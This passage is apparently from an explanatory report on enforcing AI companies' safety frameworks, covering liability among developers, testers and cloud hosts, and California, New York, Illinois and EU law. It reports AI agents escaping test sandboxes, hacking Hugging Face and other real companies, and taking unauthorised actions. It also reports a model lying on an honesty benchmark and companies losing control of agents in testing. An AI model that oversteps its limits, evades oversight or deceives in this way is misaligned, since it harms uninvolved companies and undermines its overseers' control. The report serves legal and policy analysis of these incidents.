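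That attack weakened OpenAI's position on autonomy, at least for its newer models. In July Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models that hacked Hugging Face had acted on their own over a weekend, and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Even under its own reading of the commitment, OpenAI would have to rely on other arguments, such as the claim that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

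Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston himself thought this could be disputed, because the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in the July attack may not have been severe enough. But that phrase appears in only one of the definition's two alternative parts. Under the other, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI would then have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the strategy was not new. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition.

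Even a clear finding of Critical would not be enough to show that OpenAI broke its promise to halt. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards and standards, so the company could arguably end it by writing a document. The framework's separate promise to have safeguards in place during development is stronger and probably better for a critic to rely on.

### xAI's honesty threshold

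A numerical threshold can remove much of this uncertainty, as long as everyone agrees on what it applies to. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a framework that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published in August 2025. The framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models state what they believe to be true when pressured to lie. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this account comes from the party making the accusation.

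Most of the five steps are easy here. The text was a week old and contained a promise of conduct, and the score of 71.9% was plainly above the 50% threshold. No executive needed to exercise judgement. xAI disputed scope, arguing that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

xAI broke its promise if the promise covered every model, as Gallagher's description implies, but not if it covered only general-purpose assistants. If the scope is unclear, a reader can look at the purpose of the rule. xAI might say that a test of honesty in conversation reveals little about a program that mostly writes code. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, because they take actions on a computer rather than just answering questions. xAI's argument would be much stronger if the company had written the exception into the framework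 before it knew the model's test score.

Google's case also concerned scope, but it depended on whether an upgrade counted as a new model. In February 2026 the company released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. If it had, Google may have kept its promise without publishing them, since a promise to evaluate does not necessarily require publication.

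### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been widely seen as the strictest framework in the industry, with version 3.0. The old policy committed the company to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

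A company that reserves the right to update its framework, as all twelve companies in METR's comparison did, does not break it merely by using that right. Similarly, a shop that offers free returns can withdraw the offer for future customers, but not for somebody who has already bought a coat. Anthropic would have breached its framework if it had passed a threshold without the required safeguards and changed the rule afterwards, but Gallagher does not allege that it did so.

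A critic might find it easier to show a breach of the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic cannot change by rewriting its own policy. If Anthropic went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below the level it had defined as intolerable, it could comply with its new policy and still break the commitments it made to governments at Seoul. Nobody could sue over that, however, because the commitments are voluntary.

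The rewrite also shows why the first step can be difficult. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a thinner document, to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework was legally binding but vague, and the company's more detailed policy was not binding. A critic who quotes the detailed policy in a claim under California's law may therefore be quoting the wrong document.

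Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason for the change that is relevant to the third step. He wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Still, his account suggests that the stricter the consequence of reaching a threshold, the more closely outsiders should examine a company's claim to be below it.

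### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence against OpenAI in the Codex dispute came from its own system card. A company may disclose less if it expects critics to use its admissions against it, so outsiders also need evidence that does not depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

#### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". In California, a company has 15 days from discovering an incident to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but it does not have to tell the public.

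The July attack may not have counted as such an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition, which is the same in all three laws. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack hurt nobody and caused limited financial loss, so only the fourth category could apply, and it has three conditions that must all be met.

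First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents might meet this condition because they bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers. But they may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public reports did not show whether they tried to hide what they did.

The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only tests designed to produce the behaviour in question.

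Finally, the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat, and a theft of test answers is far less serious than an event that causes mass casualties.

Their main objection is that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive, when the purpose of a report is to start one. They would make developers report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They would also require more detail. Under the existing laws, a report needs little more than a date and a short summary, from which an investigator could not learn whether the developer had seen similar incidents before or how long it took to notice this one.

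The European Union's reporting duty fits the July attack better. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition still depends on serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. But the accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI's newer framework is supposed to satisfy, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to make a first report. The duty doesn't depend on whether the model was deceptive. It is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased prototype, because the Act mainly regulates models on the European market.

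OpenAI has since supported stricter rules. According to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), the company asked California in August to extend Senate Bill 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. It has also called for mandatory national regulation with clear rules on incident reporting.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a breach long before outsiders do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation internally. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so someone outside the safety team could learn enough to notice a problem. But an internal complaint is of limited use if the person who receives it also approved the decision being challenged.

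Senate Bill 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting that the company has violated the law, or for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. They need only reasonable grounds for their belief, so they don't lose protection just because they turn out to be wrong. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

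These rules leave two gaps. First, they do not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. Second, breaking a purely voluntary pledge does not necessarily violate any law, so an employee who reveals that her employer ignored the Seoul commitments might have no protection unless she can also point to a serious danger or a false public statement.

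#### Auditors and subpoenas

An outside auditor can examine records that the public never sees, but only within the scope agreed with the company. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the July attack, OpenAI asked them to look at just one week. An audit's value also depends on the standard it uses. Gallagher suspects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. She points to financial auditing as an alternative, since an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to American companies.

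California's attorney general can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce, during an investigation and before deciding whether to sue. In the Codex dispute, the obvious target would be the Safety Advisory Group's records, because OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI's account would be more credible if the records showed that the group had discussed the autonomy condition before the launch, and less credible if the condition first appeared in a draft of the system card.

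A company can usually withhold confidential communications in which it sought legal advice. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, so records explaining a change in wording might be among the hardest evidence to obtain.

### Wording that makes a breach provable

Most of these disputes began with wording that the company could have made clearer. OpenAI might have written its misalignment safeguard like this:

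> Before more than 100 employees use a model we rate or treat as High in cybersecurity, the head of safety must sign a report showing that our safeguards would prevent it from causing severe harm. If our tests cannot rule out long-range autonomy, we will assume the model has it. This rule applies to all models, including single-purpose ones.

An investigator could check this promise by counting users and asking for the signed report. The second sentence specifies in advance who bears the uncertainty about autonomy, and the last one rules out the argument that xAI used. The company could guard against rewriting by adding that changes take effect only 30 days after publication and never apply to a model it has already begun to test. It should also keep every old version online.

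Real frameworks leave far more to the company's discretion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, argue that the framework does not secure any safeguards. The chief executive's power to accept "any residual risks" supports their argument. The newer OpenAI document is no stricter, since it leaves whether a model has reached a threshold to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To prove a breach of that provision, a critic would almost have to show that nobody at the company made a judgement.

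Discretion has a legitimate purpose, because a fixed rule can miss a danger its author did not foresee. Precise limits also give companies a reason to aim just inside them. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49% on the honesty test, one point under the limit. A company could reduce both problems by treating the limit as a minimum requirement and having a named official give written reasons for releasing any model that comes close to it.

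## How to decide which company is responsible

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned one company's framework and its own product, but often more companies are involved. A developer trains the model, an outside firm may test it, a cloud host rents out the computers it runs on, another business deploys it, and somebody else may modify it. If the model then breaks into a third party's systems, the victim has to work out which of these companies to claim compensation from.

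### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular, the firm that assessed GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skills, is an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all used it to test how well their models could hack. In one of its tests, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers made up a name for the company without realising that it matched a real domain, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real company.

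Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed a password at the company whose name matched and got into the other two with login details it found in public online repositories, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also changed that company's internal system.

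Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account later. Google said it had worked with Irregular to change the testing process. Google had not considered the incidents worth disclosing because they did not harm the hacked companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular has accepted much of the blame. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the attacks to human error and time pressure at his company, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

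Anthropic was more willing than Meta to share the blame. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that either company could have caught it. Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a generous approach to an internal review, but it is not an admission of legal liability.

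Several facts that affect liability are still disputed. Irregular wrote that the problem came from one test scenario, but Anthropic counted three incidents in three different scenarios. One unlucky choice of name is easier to excuse than an internet connection that stayed open across several tests. The reason for the name clash is also unclear. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward points out that Irregular offered three explanations: its staff made a mistake, the real domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after engineers have designed a test. These suggest anything from carelessness to bad luck.

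The companies were also slow to tell the public. Irregular says it informed the developers in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after a newspaper report. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Google was the last of the four labs to do so. In August, Irregular wrote that it was publishing its findings after public comments from "all relevant customers", which was wrong if Google was one of them.

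### Who made the promise and who controlled the test

Meta and Google both signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Irregular signed neither, and Senate Bill 53 does not require it to follow a safety framework because it is not a frontier developer. A claim about a broken commitment therefore has to be against the developer. But neither set of commitments covers how to contain a model during a test, so Meta and Google probably did not break either one. By hiring Irregular, they were arguably keeping their promise to have their models tested externally.

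The companies that the models hacked can claim for negligence without proving that anyone broke a promise. Each firm is liable for its own carelessness, so responsibility depends mainly on which firm controlled the things that went wrong. Irregular chose the name and built the environment. The developers supplied the models, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, which made them more likely to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Irregular usually had to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours. If a developer insisted on a deadline that left no time for checks, that developer was also careless.

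Irregular argues that the attacks were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That is a reasonable defence to a complaint about monitoring, but a weaker one to a complaint about the connection itself, because Lahav called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. Courts tend to be unsympathetic when a simple precaution would have prevented the harm.

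A victim also has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Indian Express, warns that this may be difficult when a model behaves harmfully for the first time. It should be easier in the Irregular case than in the Hugging Face case, where the agents escaped through an unknown flaw. Irregular had instructed the models to hack, and anyone could foresee that a hacking program with an open internet connection might attack a real system.

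A tester may also leave the connection open on purpose. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what they were allowed to do with it. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unauthorised actions that followed. A developer that agrees to such a test cannot later call the connection its contractor's mistake.

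### Liability for a contractor

A company is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but normally not for an independent contractor's, because the contractor decides how to do the job. If a plumber floods the flat below, the neighbour usually has to claim from the plumber, not the person who hired him. Meta's statement fits this rule well because it presents the mistake as Irregular's alone.

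The rule has exceptions. A company is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising a contractor, and for mistakes in any part of the work it kept control of. It may also be liable if the work is dangerous without special precautions. For example, a landowner who hires a firm to demolish a building may have to pay if a wall falls on the house next door, even if the landowner did nothing wrong. Telling a powerful model to hack as a test, with its safeguards off, seems closer to demolition than to ordinary work such as plumbing. Meta could reply that the test is safe in an isolated environment, but isolation is the kind of special precaution that the exception describes.

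Some duties stay with a company no matter whom it hires. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a garage had repaired them badly. The driver had not been careless, but the Supreme Court of California held that the duty to keep the brakes in working order could not pass to the garage. A court might treat the duty to contain a dangerous model the same way. Penalties under Senate Bill 53 already work similarly, since the developer must comply with its own framework no matter who carries out the tests.

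### When one company cannot pay

Suppose a model causes a $10 million loss during a test. A court finds the testing firm 70% at fault and the developer 30%, but the testing firm is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any company that is liable for it. If a developer is 30% at fault for a $10 million loss and a bankrupt testing firm is 70% at fault, the developer pays the full $10 million. It can then claim $7 million back from the testing firm, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim gets $3 million from the developer and loses the other $7 million. The table also shows the result if the shares of fault are reversed.

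| Rule | Victim receives if the bankrupt testing firm is 70% at fault | Victim receives if the bankrupt testing firm is 30% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $10 million |
| Several liability | $3 million | $7 million |

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a rich company that made a small mistake, because it may have to pay for everybody else's. But somebody has to cover the missing $7 million, and the developer was at least partly at fault, while the victim was not.

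American states differ on this. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses and several liability to losses such as pain and suffering. The costs of cleaning up after a hack are financial, so a Californian victim could collect them all from the developer. Florida has mostly used several liability in negligence cases since 2006, so the rules on contractors matter much more there. If the developer is liable for its contractor's carelessness as well as its own, it generally owes both shares, and the victim can recover the full $10 million.

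Frenkel reports that Irregular has raised roughly $80 million from investors. It could perhaps pay one claim of $10 million, but several large claims might ruin it. Victims therefore have a good reason to sue Meta or Google even if they think Irregular was mostly to blame.

Companies can agree in advance on who will bear these costs. A testing firm might promise to repay a developer for any claim that results from the firm's mistakes. The victim never signed that contract, so the victim can still collect $10 million from the developer under joint and several liability. The developer can then claim the full $10 million from the testing firm instead of $7 million. If the contract caps the firm's repayments at $2 million, the developer bears the other $8 million. The developer also may not be repaid in full if the firm goes bankrupt, so a sensible developer would require the firm to carry insurance.

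### The cloud host and the business that deploys the model

A cloud host is usually the hardest company to hold responsible, because it rents out computing power and may know little about the programs its customers run. It would still be liable for its own mistakes, such as connecting a network to the internet after promising to isolate it. It could also be liable if it knew that a customer's agents were attacking other companies and did nothing.

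A business that deploys a model decides what the model can access. If a travel agency gives an AI agent its customers' card details and lets it spend money without approval, the agency has created much of the risk, even though another company trained the model. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises such businesses to document how they control these risks, because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable. The developer may share the blame if the model was unsafe for ordinary use.

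Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that another company was more at fault.

### Parent companies and subsidiaries

Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet. A company that Gemini hacked might have a claim against Google, but it would normally have none against Alphabet, because the law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate persons. The parent is a shareholder, and shareholders risk only the money they have invested. This limit encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run, but it also lets a corporate group put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

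A court can ignore the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary if the two operate as one and it would be unjust to treat them separately, for instance because the parent has emptied the subsidiary's bank account. Courts rarely do this, and it is often easier to show that the parent itself did something wrong. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent is not liable merely because it controls a subsidiary, but held that it can be liable if it helped to run the polluting plant. An AI company's parent might similarly be liable if its own staff approved a dangerous test.

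This helps explain why the states suing OpenAI have named several of its companies. California's lawsuit names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which concerns ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, names five companies as well as Sam Altman.

| OpenAI company | Its role, according to Florida |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent that sets the group's safety mission and policies |
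| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company, which builds, markets and distributes the products |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo, and benefits from its business |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops ChatGPT and manages its subscriptions |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core technology |

Florida's case against the Foundation is fairly strong on this point because it relies on the Foundation's own conduct. Its case against OpenAI Global looks weaker, since every parent benefits from its subsidiary's business. But outsiders can't easily tell which company made a decision, and if a state sued only one, that company might blame another. An injunction also has to bind a company that can carry it out, so an order about testing would achieve little if it applied only to the company that owns the patents.

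### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Users may also be able to remove the model's safeguards by training it further, which is known as fine-tuning.

If criminals fine-tune an open-weight model and use it to attack a hospital, they are liable, but the hospital may never find them. The developer's liability is much less certain, because in negligence law another person's deliberate crime often relieves a company of liability, unless the company should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it.

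Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out whether a malicious user could make it highly capable in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI also asked outside assessors to review its methods. A developer that has taken these steps can hardly claim it never foresaw that users might modify its model in harmful ways, but it also has good evidence that it took care. If courts used these tests only as evidence against developers, fewer developers would run them.

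Supporters of developer liability argue that the developer alone decides whether to publish a model's weights, and that this decision is the last chance to prevent misuse. Because nobody can undo the release, the developer should be more careful beforehand. If publishing the weights ended the developer's liability, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away.

Opponents reply that no developer can test every possible change to its model, and that many developers earn nothing directly from their open models. Large companies might afford the risk of lawsuits, but universities and small firms might stop publishing, and independent researchers would have fewer models to study. It may also be hard to prove that the developer's model made any difference, since the criminals could have used another one.

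A fair compromise would depend on where the dangerous ability came from. If the model could already hack hospitals and a little fine-tuning only removed its refusals, the developer created the ability and should have found it before release. If criminals used their own data to teach the model to hack, the developer has a much better defence.

Under European Union guidelines on the AI Act, responsibility depends instead on computing power. As a rule of thumb, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This makes sense for a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but removing a model's safeguards can take only a tiny fraction of that computing power, so some of the most dangerous modifications fall well below the threshold.

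## Laws that bind companies to their own safety frameworks

Once a victim or a regulator knows which company is responsible, they need a law that gives them a claim against it. For a broken safety framework, the most direct such law is a statute that requires the company to follow the framework it wrote. The state can then penalise the company for not following it or for misstating how well it does.

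A law on summer camps could work the same way. Each camp would publish a plan for keeping children safe in the lake and pay a penalty if it broke the plan. An inspector wouldn't need to know how many lifeguards a lake requires, because she could count them and compare the number with the plan. The legislature also wouldn't have to write technical rules that might soon be out of date, which is a big advantage in AI. The disadvantage is that a camp could promise only one lifeguard for 200 children and still comply.

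The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this kind of regulation in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation. In his version, a public agency would first review each company's rules and send back any that were too weak. California enforces companies' rules without this prior review.

### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 basic calculations to train. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a group like Alphabet can't avoid this duty by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But a start-up that trains a leading model with investors' money and has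 sold very little doesn't need a framework, however dangerous its model is.

SB 53 requires the framework to address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a company adds a privacy promise to the framework, SB 53 probably does not make that promise binding.

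A large developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights and internal governance. Another topic is the risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

This last topic closely fits the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's framework promised close monitoring and OpenAI did not provide it, the state could seek a penalty without proving that anybody suffered harm. OpenAI might reply that a promise about catastrophic risk does not cover the theft of test answers. The state could answer that the framework is about managing risk, and that a company that fails to contain its agents takes the same risk whether they go on to steal test answers or attack a hospital.

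A company must review its framework at least once a year, and can change it at any time without permission. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. But by the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework, so an attentive reader might notice that the report doesn't match the published framework. Giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as a release, so a company doesn't have to publish a report for tests like Irregular's.

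SB 53 also bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how far they comply with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A press officer who writes that all test machines are offline, without asking the engineers, may believe it, but the statement is hardly reasonable.

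The exception protects only statements. A company that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it has no similar defence. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for instance, if a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company's public claim that it had complied might still be lawful, but the breach itself could lead to a penalty.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but owe no penalty under it.

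Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Hugging Face or a watchdog like the Midas Project could not, though either could send him evidence. A company may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the redacted information for five years, which gives the attorney general time to demand it.

### New York and Illinois

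New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had stricter penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, until an amendment cut both by 90%. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three states' laws follow the same template.

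| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Establish and publish safety protocols | Publish and implement a safety framework |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
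| Who can seek the penalty | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | Illinois's attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A California company therefore has to comply if its model operates in New York. The law exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

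New York's RAISE Act improves on SB 53 mainly by giving a public body the job of monitoring the companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers. Companies must report a qualifying safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An office that follows the same few companies all year is more likely to notice a quiet change to a framework than an attorney general who also handles many other matters, such as fraud and pollution.

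Illinois relies on auditors instead. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the annual compliance audit a first. The law also includes rules on what the auditors can access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This goes further than the White House Accord, which lets a company keep its auditor's findings private. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that the later start date for audits will give developers time to combine their compliance work for the three states. The delay also means that the first audits will come well over a year after the Hugging Face attack.

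### What California added in 2026

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary and says the organisations will need appropriate expertise. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

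Neither bill requires a developer to hire an assessor, but together with SB 53 they allow a company to make a much stronger promise than before. If a large developer writes in its framework that a verification organisation will assess every new model before release, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. The register may also help signatories of the White House Accord find a suitable auditor.

The two bills do not give OpenAI the stronger monitoring rules it asked for in August. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill adds a new chapter to the state's Government Code, whereas SB 53's duties on frameworks are in the Business and Professions Code. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists only SB 813 and AB 1405 under AI governance, audits and oversight. SB 53 therefore appears to be unchanged. OpenAI made its request in the last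 month of a two-year legislative session, which left very little time for a new proposal.

### The European Union's route

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

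These duties are general: a provider must mitigate systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specify how many weeks of testing are enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework with defined levels of risk, to follow it, and to report on each model before placing it on the European market. It must also send the European AI Office any framework update within five business days.

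Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. Until official technical standards exist, a provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account the company's commitments under the Code. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost a large company more than the fine.

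### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. The Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, and no fine under Article 101 is publicly known. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known either, although the law had been in force for eleven months and a possible test case arose in February.

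The closest thing to enforcement is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 might still matter because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

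The state may have had good reasons to lead with the older law. That law's penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, but courts can count many violations when a misleading statement reaches many people. The older law also lets the state seek court orders and the surrender of profits, which SB 53 does not provide for.

The investigation has also shown how little outsiders may know. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. That gap does not prove that OpenAI broke SB 53, because many of the incidents may fall outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted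 documents. If that is true, even the one official who can enforce SB 53 has struggled to find out whether OpenAI kept its promises.

### Are the penalties large enough?

In the earlier hypothetical, a company could save $50 million by skipping eight weeks of promised testing, with a 20% chance of enforcement. The penalty had to reach $250 million to make keeping the promise worthwhile. The table compares the penalties under each law with that figure.

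| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 250 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 84 |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of $20 billion | 3% of turnover, or $600 million | 1 |

The legislatures' revisions made a big difference. At the $10 million penalty California first considered, 25 violations would have been enough, and under New York's original penalties, nine would have been.

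SB 53 leaves unclear how a court should count violations. Skipping the tests could count as a single violation because the company broke one promise about one model. If a court instead counted each of the 56 days as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $56 million, slightly more than the company saved. But with a 20% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty would still be only about $11 million.

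Several states could also penalize the same conduct. If the company had never broken these laws before and each state counted one violation, California, New York and Illinois together could collect at most $3 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about an hour and twenty minutes.

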